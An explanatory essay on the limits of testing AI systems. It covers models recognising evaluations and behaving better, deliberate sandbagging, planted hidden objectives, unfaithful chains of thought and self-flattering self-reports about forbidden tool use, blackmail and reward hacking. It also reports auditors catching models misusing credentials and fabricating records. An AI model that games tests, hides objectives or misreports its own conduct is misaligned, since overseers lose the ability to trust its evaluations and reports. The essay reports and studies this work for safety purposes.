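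A language model might recognise some tests and miss others. Suppose it fails at rate p in real use, but in a fraction r of the trials it recognises the test and behaves well. The tester then sees failures at the rate (1 − r)p, and her 3,000 clean trials limit only that product:

(1 − r)p ≤ 0.1%, so p ≤ 0.1% / (1 − r)

If the model recognises half the trials, the limit on p doubles to 0.2%. If it recognises 90%, the limit is 1%, and if it recognises 99%, the limit is 10%, or 100,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognises every trial, the trials set no limit on p. Three million trials would be no better than 3,000, since the model would behave well in all of them.

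The tester usually doesn't know r. The formula also assumes that a model is equally likely to recognise a trial as a test whether or not it would otherwise have failed it. But the trials that most tempt a model to misbehave may also look the most like tests.

### Do models behave differently in tests?

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may mention its suspicion in its reply or in the reasoning it writes beforehand, or the only signs may be in its activations.

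Anthropic tries to measure both. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post about the company's newest system card, describes the method. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

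If Mythos 5.2 hid its failures in 43% of trials and behaved normally in the rest, the limit from 3,000 clean trials would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.18%. This illustration is rough because the 43% depends on a judge's reading of the model's internals, but it suggests that a model has to recognise nearly all tests before the limit becomes too high to be useful. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

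Safety tests can make a model look more dangerous than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, published by OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The models were working as agents on long tasks and ran into warnings, restrictions or other obstacles. All six responded properly less often in the tests than in real use.

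Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling a model that someone was evaluating it made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. So these models may have failed partly because they misunderstood what the tester wanted.

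peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a larger effect in the direction that people usually fear. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut that a model isn't supposed to take. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, this fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

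These figures come from a single environment and a single added line, which peralice picked as the most telling of the changes tried in earlier work. The post describes the research as very tentative. The figures don't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's results. The added line stated both that the task was a benchmark and what it measured, so it may have worked by revealing the benchmark's purpose. The two studies also tested different models.

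Fable 5.2 also looked unusually honest on the rest of peralice's benchmark, almost never cheating in most environments. But it cheated when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw in the scoring. A tester who used only the recognisable traps would have concluded that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem of cheating.

A model could also deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report discusses this behaviour, called sandbagging, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A person might instruct the model to do it, or the model might do it by itself to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic also says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

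Developers can respond by making tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having different models continue them. If the task involves software tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses, and a mistake in the simulation can reveal to the model that it is being tested. OpenAI adds that newer models easily spot artificial settings that looked realistic to older ones, so testers have to keep making the settings more realistic.

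Watching the model in real use is the closest thing to a road test. OpenAI also does this, but its monitors can miss misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and some failures are too serious to wait for. OpenAI also has AI auditors search for failures by changing the task and trying again. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Ordinary tests still have some value. OpenAI found that models that scored better in its tests tended to do better in real use, so a tester can often tell which of two models behaves better even if she can't say how often either will fail.

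### Proving that something is absent

In May 2026, Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs, an AI research company, argued that some safety claims are beyond the reach of behavioural tests altogether. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, start from an asymmetry. If a model explains how to pick a lock, it has shown that it can. But a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. They sort claims accordingly:

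| Claim | Are behavioural tests enough? | Does it need evidence from internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or on sensitivity to changes in the input | Yes | No |
| The model has a capability | Yes | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model doesn't deceive | No | Yes |

Behavioural tests can provide some evidence that a model has no hidden objective, but they provide little if the model would be good at hiding one. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with such an objective would always pass her tests, a clean record leaves her suspicion at 10%. If the tests would expose the objective half the time, a clean record lowers her suspicion to about 5%, since (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.053. The auditor doesn't know how well the model would hide an objective, so she doesn't know how far a clean record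 should lower her suspicion.

The Volkswagen case doesn't fit the table well. Nitrogen oxide emissions are ordinary and measurable, much closer to the claims in the first row than to hidden objectives, yet the official test still missed the problem. A second behavioural test, on the road, exposed it without anyone reading the software. Whether a product can tell when it is being tested, and behaves differently if so, seems to matter at least as much as the type of claim. The retailer's assistant has a measurable lean and probably cannot hide it, so the tester's 710 recommendations are good evidence about that lean.

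Seth and Sankarapu argue that aviation and medicine can manage with statistical limits from tests in a way that language models cannot. They say that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry restricts the conditions in which these products operate. Nothing similar limits what people may ask a language model. They would revise their view if testers began to catch hidden objectives routinely before release without looking at a model's internals.

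They also concede that methods for reading a model's internals can't yet close the gap alone. Models appear to represent more concepts than they have separate activations, so one activation may help represent several unrelated concepts. Some elaborate tools for separating these concepts do worse than a simple probe.

Probes can do rather well under favourable conditions. Seth and Sankarapu cite work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Their usefulness depends on how common deception is. If 1,000 replies in a million were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 950 of them but would also flag about 9,990 honest replies, so only about one flagged reply in eleven would be deceptive. An auditor could use the flags to choose which transcripts to read, but not as proof that a model had been deceptive.

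Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that it could replace one kind of weak assurance with another. A probe may find the same signal every time without the model using that signal for anything that matters to safety. Rubin and colleagues' probe extracted some information from a network with random weights, and a regulator who saw only a good score might not think to ask about that. A probe's result would also look more scientific than a list of refusals, so people might trust it too much.

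They respond by requiring three kinds of evidence together. In their proposed pilot scheme, a developer first makes a checkable claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. A probe must then predict from the model's activations whether a request calls for that refusal. Activation patching must identify parts of the model that the refusal depends on, and disabling them must reduce refusals by a set amount. Finally, a comparison with the model before safety training must show that the signal emerged during that training. Each method has weaknesses, but it would be harder for a developer to fool all three.

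This answer is reasonable for claims like the one in their example, but less convincing for hidden objectives, which were the original reason for turning to internals. A tester can train a probe on labeled examples of harmful requests, but she can't label examples of an objective she hasn't identified. The method is also hard to apply to the largest models. Seth and Sankarapu think outsiders could securely run probes and small patching experiments today on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but could not securely run full patching on models with more than about 400 billion weights. If the pilot failed, they would want governments to require weaker safety claims from developers rather than accept weaker evidence for strong claims.

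### Two blind exercises

Researchers can measure how well auditors find flaws by giving them a model in which someone else has planted one. A model trained for this purpose is called a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists use.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. Reward models have quirks that a language model can exploit. The researchers trained their model on invented documents describing such quirks, then trained it to exploit some of them. One supposed quirk was that reward models give recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, so the model would add chocolate where it didn't belong.

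Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective. They attacked the model with unusual prompts, searched the data, and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many components that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send queries and did not find the objective.

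Seth and Sankarapu present this as a success for the study of internals. It is certainly evidence that more access helps, but the fourth team lacked both the training data and the weights, so the comparison between teams doesn't show how much either contributed. Finding the invented documents gave a team a large clue, and real developers may have no such documents to find. The exercise also used only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so it couldn't show how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model without one.

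The UK AI Security Institute's exercise did include normal models, and the auditors had a harder time. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team had to work out which ones. It could query the models, inspect their internals and train them further, but it couldn't reliably distinguish the underperformers from the others.

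Queries failed because the underperforming models imitated a weaker model so convincingly that their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. Probes were more promising, but the first team had trained other behaviours into the models, and these misled the second team when it used probes in a straightforward way.

Fine-tuning worked best. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the underperforming models to their full ability. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an auditor who took any improvement as proof of sandbagging would wrongly flag some of those models.

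For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model was holding back. A developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know what it can do at its best, and can train the model first and measure it afterwards. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now. However, people had built the underperformance into their models, and a model that learned to underperform by itself might respond differently.

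The same remedy is harder to apply to hidden objectives. A tester can demonstrate the correct answer to a chemistry question, but she can't demonstrate how to disclose an objective unless she already knows what it is. Some researchers have instead tried to train models to report whatever they have learned, for example with small add-ons called introspection adapters.

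## Can a model say how it reached an answer?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers had also traced the calculation that produced the 95, and it looked quite different from the method the model described.

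The model ran two calculations side by side. One estimated the size of the answer. Parts of the model that responded to adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated other parts that represented a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit. The model had in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gave a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

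Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through many small weight adjustments that made its predictions more accurate. Nothing obvious in this process would make the explanation match the calculation.

The explanation was wrong about what had just happened inside the model, although it was mathematically correct. The model may have interpreted the question as a request to show its working.

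### How far to trust the trace

The comparison depends on how accurate the tracing is. One activation may help represent several unrelated concepts, so the researchers built a replacement model, in which 30 million "features" replace part of the original network and roughly reproduce its activations. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers then worked out which features influenced which others on a given prompt and discarded the weak links. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method.

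The replacement isn't exact, and the researchers can't interpret the terms they add to cover the difference. They also don't replace the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, so a trace doesn't explain what those layers do. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples come from that quarter.

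For these reasons, they treat a trace as a hypothesis and test it by changing activations in the original model. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when Claude was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is the expected result if the feature adds last digits, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

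Other research offers some support. Neuronpedia, a website for research on the internals of models, reports that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended this kind of tracing. IAIFI, a physics and AI institute, describes separate work at MIT in which language models represented numbers as points on spirals and added them by rotating the spirals. This method differs in detail from what Anthropic found, but it doesn't involve carrying the one either.

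A trace captures only a fraction of what a model does, so Claude could have done some carrying in the untraced part. Even then, its explanation left out the rough estimate, so it was badly incomplete at best. The case shows that a model can describe a standard method when it used another. It can't show how often this happens, because it covers only one sum and one model, released in October 2024.

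### Four pairs of stockings

People also give reasons that had little to do with what they did. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe a supposed consumer survey in which they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left.

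Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position might have mattered, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by asking themselves what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, not by looking inward. Quality, unlike position, is a plausible reason to choose stockings. On this theory, people will often be right about themselves because the real cause is often the plausible one, but a stranger would be right just as often.

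Another of their experiments supports this. They had students read a distressing scene from a John Updike novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the scene without the passage wrongly predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports were no more accurate than an outsider's guess.

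Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also don't rule out that people could report such causes, for example after coaching or if interrupted while choosing. The usual reading of the stockings experiment is still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who use the experiment to dismiss introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to observe.

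A language model is trained on a great many human explanations, so it should be very good at producing plausible causes. The shopping assistant's stated criteria for comparing kettles (price, capacity and reviews) are the ones almost any shop would give. A tester therefore learns most when she has planted an implausible cause herself.

### Hints in the question

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. It might be better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use it to reach the answer.

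Researchers test this by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time. Suppose the model first answers B, and the hint says that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model then answers C, the hint presumably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint's influence. The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers where it does.

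Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They found that features of the prompt, such as an expert's suggested answer, systematically influenced models' answers even when the models' reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, did so 39% of the time.

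A larger replication gave a more favourable result. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these cases, or 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of weights a model used for each token was a poor predictor of how faithful it was.

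DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 39% in the earlier one and 74.8% in Young's, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the online version of the model may have changed between the studies, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

How often a model is found to acknowledge a hint depends heavily on how its reasoning is graded. Young used two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a program counted any reasoning that contained certain phrases as an acknowledgement, and three other language models voted on the rest. The table shows how often each method found an acknowledgement. It leaves out the sixth kind of hint, which moved the suggested answer to position A and rarely worked.

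| What the hint tells the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

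The professor hint ranks second from the bottom under one method and top under the other. A model may write that a professor favours C and then argue for C on other grounds. A phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for signs that the answer depended on the hint may not. I would be wary of any single faithfulness rate reported without a description of the judge.

### When reasoning leaves out the hint

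In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the test. They argue that reasoning which omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a model's calculation is spread over a vast number of activations and a few sentences can't include everything that affected it.

One of their tests measures whether the reasoning affects the answer at all. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. The researchers take reasoning that the model wrote when it saw the hint, attach it to the question without the hint, and compare:

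indirect effect = p(plain question, hinted reasoning) − p(plain question, plain reasoning)

For example, if p rose from 10% to 40%, the reasoning alone would account for 30 percentage points. The professor hint altered the reasoning, which in turn altered the answer, in cases where the reasoning never mentioned the professor. This effect was measurable for all three small models tested, on all three sets of questions.

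This is good evidence that the reasoning affects the answer, but weaker evidence that it is an honest account. In one example that Lindsey and colleagues traced, Claude worked backwards from an answer it was supposed to reach, inventing an intermediate value that would lead to it. Such reasoning could still do well on this test, because pasting it under the plain question would push a model towards the hinted answer.

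Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer each question many times. Over 16 attempts under the professor hint, Google's gemma-3-4b-it had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once. They take this as a sign that the model often omits the hint only because a single explanation is short. But a model that mentioned the hint in just 13% of attempts would have about the same chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and a customer normally sees only one answer.

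They reply that chance mentions should have become more common under every kind of hint, but in the small models the figures for two of the three hints stayed almost flat. That doesn't settle the question, because a hint that a model mentions once in a thousand attempts would have only a 1.6% chance of being mentioned at least once in 16 attempts. Also, only 36% of the reasoning that their automated judge flagged as mentioning the hint actually did. They repeated some of their other tests using only reasoning that contained no hint words, and those conclusions held.

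Their distinction is still useful. If the reasoning omits the professor, the steps it does contain may have mattered. But a tester usually wants to know why the answer changed from B to C, and can't learn that from the reasoning.

### Missing information and unstated information

A model may give a wrong account of how it reached an answer because it has no usable information about what it did, or because it has the information but doesn't state it. A better question or some training might fix the second problem, but questioning can't fix the first.

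The addition case doesn't distinguish between these. Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps that led to 95, but not the steps that led to the explanation. Some record of the rough estimate might have been available to the model while it wrote about carrying the one.

Many reasoning models produce a long working text and then a separate answer for the user, so hint experiments can check each for mentions of the hint. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for words related to the hint, using the same runs as before. In the 10,506 cases where the model followed the hint, such words appeared only in the working text 55.4% of the time, in both places 32.4%, in neither 11.8%, and only in the answer 0.5%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was the most extreme case, with hint words in 93% of its working texts and in none of its 819 answers.

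In many of these cases, the model had written about the hint but left it out of what the user would read. The 55.4% may be too high, because the search words included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in thousands of words about physics without referring to any hint. Young suggests that training which rewards only the final answer may teach models to drop such remarks, so leaving them out needn't be concealment.

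Writing about the professor shows that the model had registered the hint, but not that it had any information about the hint's effect, just as the shoppers could see which pair was on the right without knowing that its position influenced them. The 11.8% with no hint words in either text are even harder to interpret, because the model may have had no information about the influence or may have described it in other words.

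Tracing gives clearer evidence in one unusual case, where a model didn't state information that affected its behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues examined the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue high scores by exploiting the supposed quirks of reward models. A feature representing those quirks was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one when they gave the model the same messages without conversation formatting. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance that the model would add an unrequested verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%. Training had penalised the model for mentioning the quirks, and it didn't disclose them when asked.

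Even if this model had confessed, its confession would have needed checking. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered chocolate, which was one of the supposed quirks. The trace showed that this answer came mostly from a separate habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food came up, and only a little from the features for the quirks.

Plunkett and colleagues found a way to detect unstated information without examining the model's internals. In their experiment with 100 fictional characters, including Macbeth and Thor, GPT-4o's reports of how heavily it weighed each attribute of an option correlated at 0.54 with the measured weights. For GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.50.

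The researchers then trained the models to report their decision weights by showing them the correct weights for 50 of the characters, and asked about the other 50. They swapped the two halves, repeated the process, and averaged the results. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result the researchers cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

The decision weights were random, so learning that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings doesn't help predict what Thor wants in a refrigerator. The reporting examples therefore couldn't have supplied the answers about other characters. The models must already have contained information about those characters that they reported badly or not at all. Some of the gain may have come from learning that tastes can be strange, but that would help only if the models also had some information about whose tastes were strange and how.

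The same training improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result looks more useful because it concerns preferences the models already had, but it is harder to interpret. A model that uses common sense to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean can also use common sense to guess how it chose. The main experiment ruled that out by using random weights.

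Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning on a character's choices might also have taught the models to describe that character correctly, so that they could answer without examining anything. Other researchers have tested for introspection more directly by inserting a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it notices.

A tester who can fine-tune a copy of the shopping assistant could adapt the reporting exercise. She would give the copy random brand preferences for toasters, pans and other products, train it to report some of them correctly, and then ask about kettles. If it named Ostrel, and a copy of the general-purpose model given the same training didn't, the retailer's training had probably left information in the assistant about its preference for Ostrel that it wasn't reporting. If the copy still reported no preference,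 she would learn much less, because the information might be missing or her training might have failed to bring it out.

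## Does a model know how it tends to behave?

The tester needed 1,000 trials to measure how strongly the shopping assistant leans towards Ostrel. If the assistant knew its own habits, she could have asked it instead. Asking takes much less work than running trials, and she could also ask about situations that are too rare or too dangerous to stage. Some early experiments suggested that asking might work.

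### The hopeful results

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict features of their own replies. Given a prompt, a model predicted a feature of its answer, such as the second word, without first answering. The researchers then ran the prompt to check the prediction. They also trained other models on records of the first model's behaviour, but these predicted its replies less accurately than it did. The researchers took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs lacks.

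In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues studied habits instead of single replies. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) mentions one case, in which models that had learned to write insecure code could say, "The code I write is insecure". The retailer's assistant is in a similar position, since its training conversations were full of Ostrel kettles but never mentioned a preference.

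The same paper raises two doubts about claims of introspection. Models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of it, so ordinary models may lack the ability. And even without introspection, a model may predict its own behavior better than another model can, simply because the two learned from different data.

### Taking the self out of the question

A model's description of its own behavior can also be accurate without reflecting self-knowledge. Suppose a model estimates that it gives in to pushy users about 20% of the time, and the estimate is correct. The estimate may reflect self-knowledge, or it may only reflect training data about AI assistants in general, which give in about that often.

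In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried to tell these explanations apart. They asked models how often they would do something, then asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". A model with real knowledge of itself should do better on the question about itself. They also tried to predict each model's behaviour without asking it, by averaging how other models had behaved.

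Six of the nine tests covered demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, factual knowledge, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), lying under pressure, misuse of forbidden tools, and scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents. Another measured reward hacking, in this case choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points. The last two used a simulated airline help desk to count how often the model broke the airline's rules and how often it passed the customer to a human. The researchers tested six small and medium-sized models. They also tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, which made 12 entries in total.

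### Pushing back on a correct answer

In the sycophancy test, for example, a model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of many subjects. After each answer, the user insists that a different option is right. The researchers calculate how often the model abandons a correct answer in each subject, then ask the model to predict these rates.

They score the predictions by correlation:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²)

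Here pᵢ is the predicted rate for subject i, mᵢ is the measured rate, p̄ and m̄ are the averages over all subjects, and Σ means the sum over all subjects. Suppose a model predicts that it will give way on 20% of its correct answers in law, 10% in physics and 30% in philosophy, and the measured rates are 10%, 20% and 60%. The predictions differ from their average by 0, −10 and +10, and the measured rates differ from theirs by −20, −10 and +30. The top of the formula is 0 + 100 + 300 = 400, the bottom is √(200 × 1,400) ≈ 529, and r is about 0.76.

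Correlation measures how well a model predicts where it is weakest and ignores whether its predictions are too high or too low overall. Predictions of 5%, 10% and 30% would have scored a perfect 1, although each is half the true figure. If a model predicts the same rate for every subject, the correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero), and Blandfort and Pawar count it as 0.

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject. When the researchers showed it the test questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at +0.20. The average behaviour of the other models was a better predictor, correlating with Llama's at +0.37 without any self-report from Llama.

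### What the answers were about

The pattern was similar across the nine tests. The table shows how well each source predicted a model's measured behaviour, averaged over models and tests.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing some of its own past results | +0.19 |
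| Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, after seeing the same results | +0.28 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the test questions | +0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the test questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Extra information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance, so the safe conclusion is that removing the model from the question made the results no worse.

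The +0.35 is less damaging than it looks because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their separate mistakes. A fairer comparison is whether a single model's answers match its own behaviour better than they match other models' behaviour. The correlations were +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with other models', so the answers showed almost no self-knowledge.

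A model can't show self-knowledge if all models behave alike, so Blandfort and Pawar also estimated how much there was to know. Let r_pool be the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others. Let c be the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that even a perfect predictor could reach when each measured rate comes from a limited number of trials. The share of measurable variation that is specific to the model is then:

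share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

If r_pool were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be about 56%. It was only about 4% for factual knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard, so a poor result there is weak evidence about self-knowledge. It was about 97% for breaking the airline's rules, but that result is also weak evidence, because each model had only seven rates to predict and saw only the opening of a long conversation.

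Demographic bias is the most informative case because about 76% of the variation was specific to the model, and the models could see each question in full. Their predictions still scored +0.26 both when the question was about themselves and when it was about AI agents in general.

There is a little evidence that models know something about how they tend to behave. When models could see the test questions, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of +0.12 with their actual behaviour, after controlling for what could be predicted from other models' behaviour. This might reflect slight self-knowledge, or it might come from reading the questions carefully, which an outsider could do equally well.

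Before scoring the final data, Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 expected outcomes. Nine held as stated, one held in part and three failed. One of the failures involved using test results to predict behaviour. The researchers had another model write new scenarios from a description, ran each model on them, and used the results to predict its behaviour on the real test. These predictions scored only +0.14. The researchers expected a higher score when the model writing the scenarios had the real test questions as a guide, but the score was +0.11.

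That result suggests that direct testing isn't always better than asking, but the method worked much better in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, where it reached +0.56, higher than every other source.

### I would not

The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. In the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they could see the test questions, the gap was 9 points. For factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the final results, so it should be tested again.

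Denial was strongest on PropensityBench, a test that puts a model under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool. Every model predicted it would never do so, and on average the models understated their rate by 42 percentage points. Describing the behavior in more detail could make denial worse. One of Google's Gemini models predicted it would reward-hack 75% of the time on average, but its prediction fell to 0% when the researchers spelled out that this meant picking the wrong answer for points.

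The replies suggest why. Models asked "would you" tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", but when asked about a typical assistant, they estimated a frequency. People do something similar. A cashier asked whether she would ever short-change a customer will say no, and may then guess that three cashiers in 100 would.

Asking about AI agents in general was no more accurate, on average, than asking models about themselves. When the models could see the test questions, the average error was 23 percentage points for questions about themselves and 24 for questions about agents in general. For reward hacking, the rates models gave for themselves, based on a description, were only 2 points too low on average, while their rates for agents in general were 31 points too high. The general question removes the models' tendency to flatter themselves, but it leaves errors of about the same size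 in both directions.

The data do not show that larger models were better at this. On the four tests suitable for the comparison, the self-reports of the three most advanced models scored only 0.02 higher than those of the smaller ones. The margin of error runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement with scale remains possible.

### Training a model on its own record

If a model can't report its habits accurately, a developer could try training it to. She could measure the shopping assistant, find that it recommends Ostrel 71% of the time, and fine-tune it to report 71% when asked. But fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the recommendations. If the retrained assistant recommends Ostrel 60% of the time, the 71% it reports is accurate only for the version before fine-tuning. She could measure again and train it to say 60%, but that might change the behaviour again. She would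 have to repeat this until the report matched the behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of this on four models. They measured how much more readily each model affirmed a behaviour when "yes" was the affirming answer than when "no" was, a tendency that differs a lot between models. They then trained each model on its own measured rates and asked it to predict its tendency on topics left out of the training. Training improved the predictions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the correlation between predicted and measured tendencies rose from −0.17 to about +0.72.

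Retraining also changed the habit itself. In Gemma 4 31B the change was about 5 percentage points on average, so the model's reports stayed nearly up to date. In Llama 3.3 70B it was about 27 points, so the model's reports partly described how it behaved before retraining.

The improvement didn't generalise far either. The models' self-reports got better on the demographic-bias test, but partly because training had made their behaviour more typical and therefore easier for anyone to predict. Self-reports on factual knowledge and sycophancy didn't improve consistently.

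### Predicting the effect of a small change

A tester could ask for less than a general account of the model's habits by showing the model a particular prompt and asking whether a particular change would alter its answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026) presents a benchmark of nine such tasks.

In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered a school maths problem with 623. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine out of ten trials, and Gemini in all ten. But when the researchers showed each model both versions and asked whether its final answer would differ, both models said no.

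High scores on such questions can be misleading. If an edit changes a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore compare each model with a simple rule that uses only the overall rate at which the model's answers change. By this measure, current models had some skill but were far from perfect, and more capable models were not always better.

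Claude Opus 4.7 made a plausible mistake when the researchers asked how often it would use any of a list of built-in functions in a certain short program. It reasoned that programmers nearly always use max() for this, and gave a probability of 92%. In five attempts, it used one of the listed functions once. It seems to have described what programmers usually do, much as the Claude model in the addition example described the method children learn at school.

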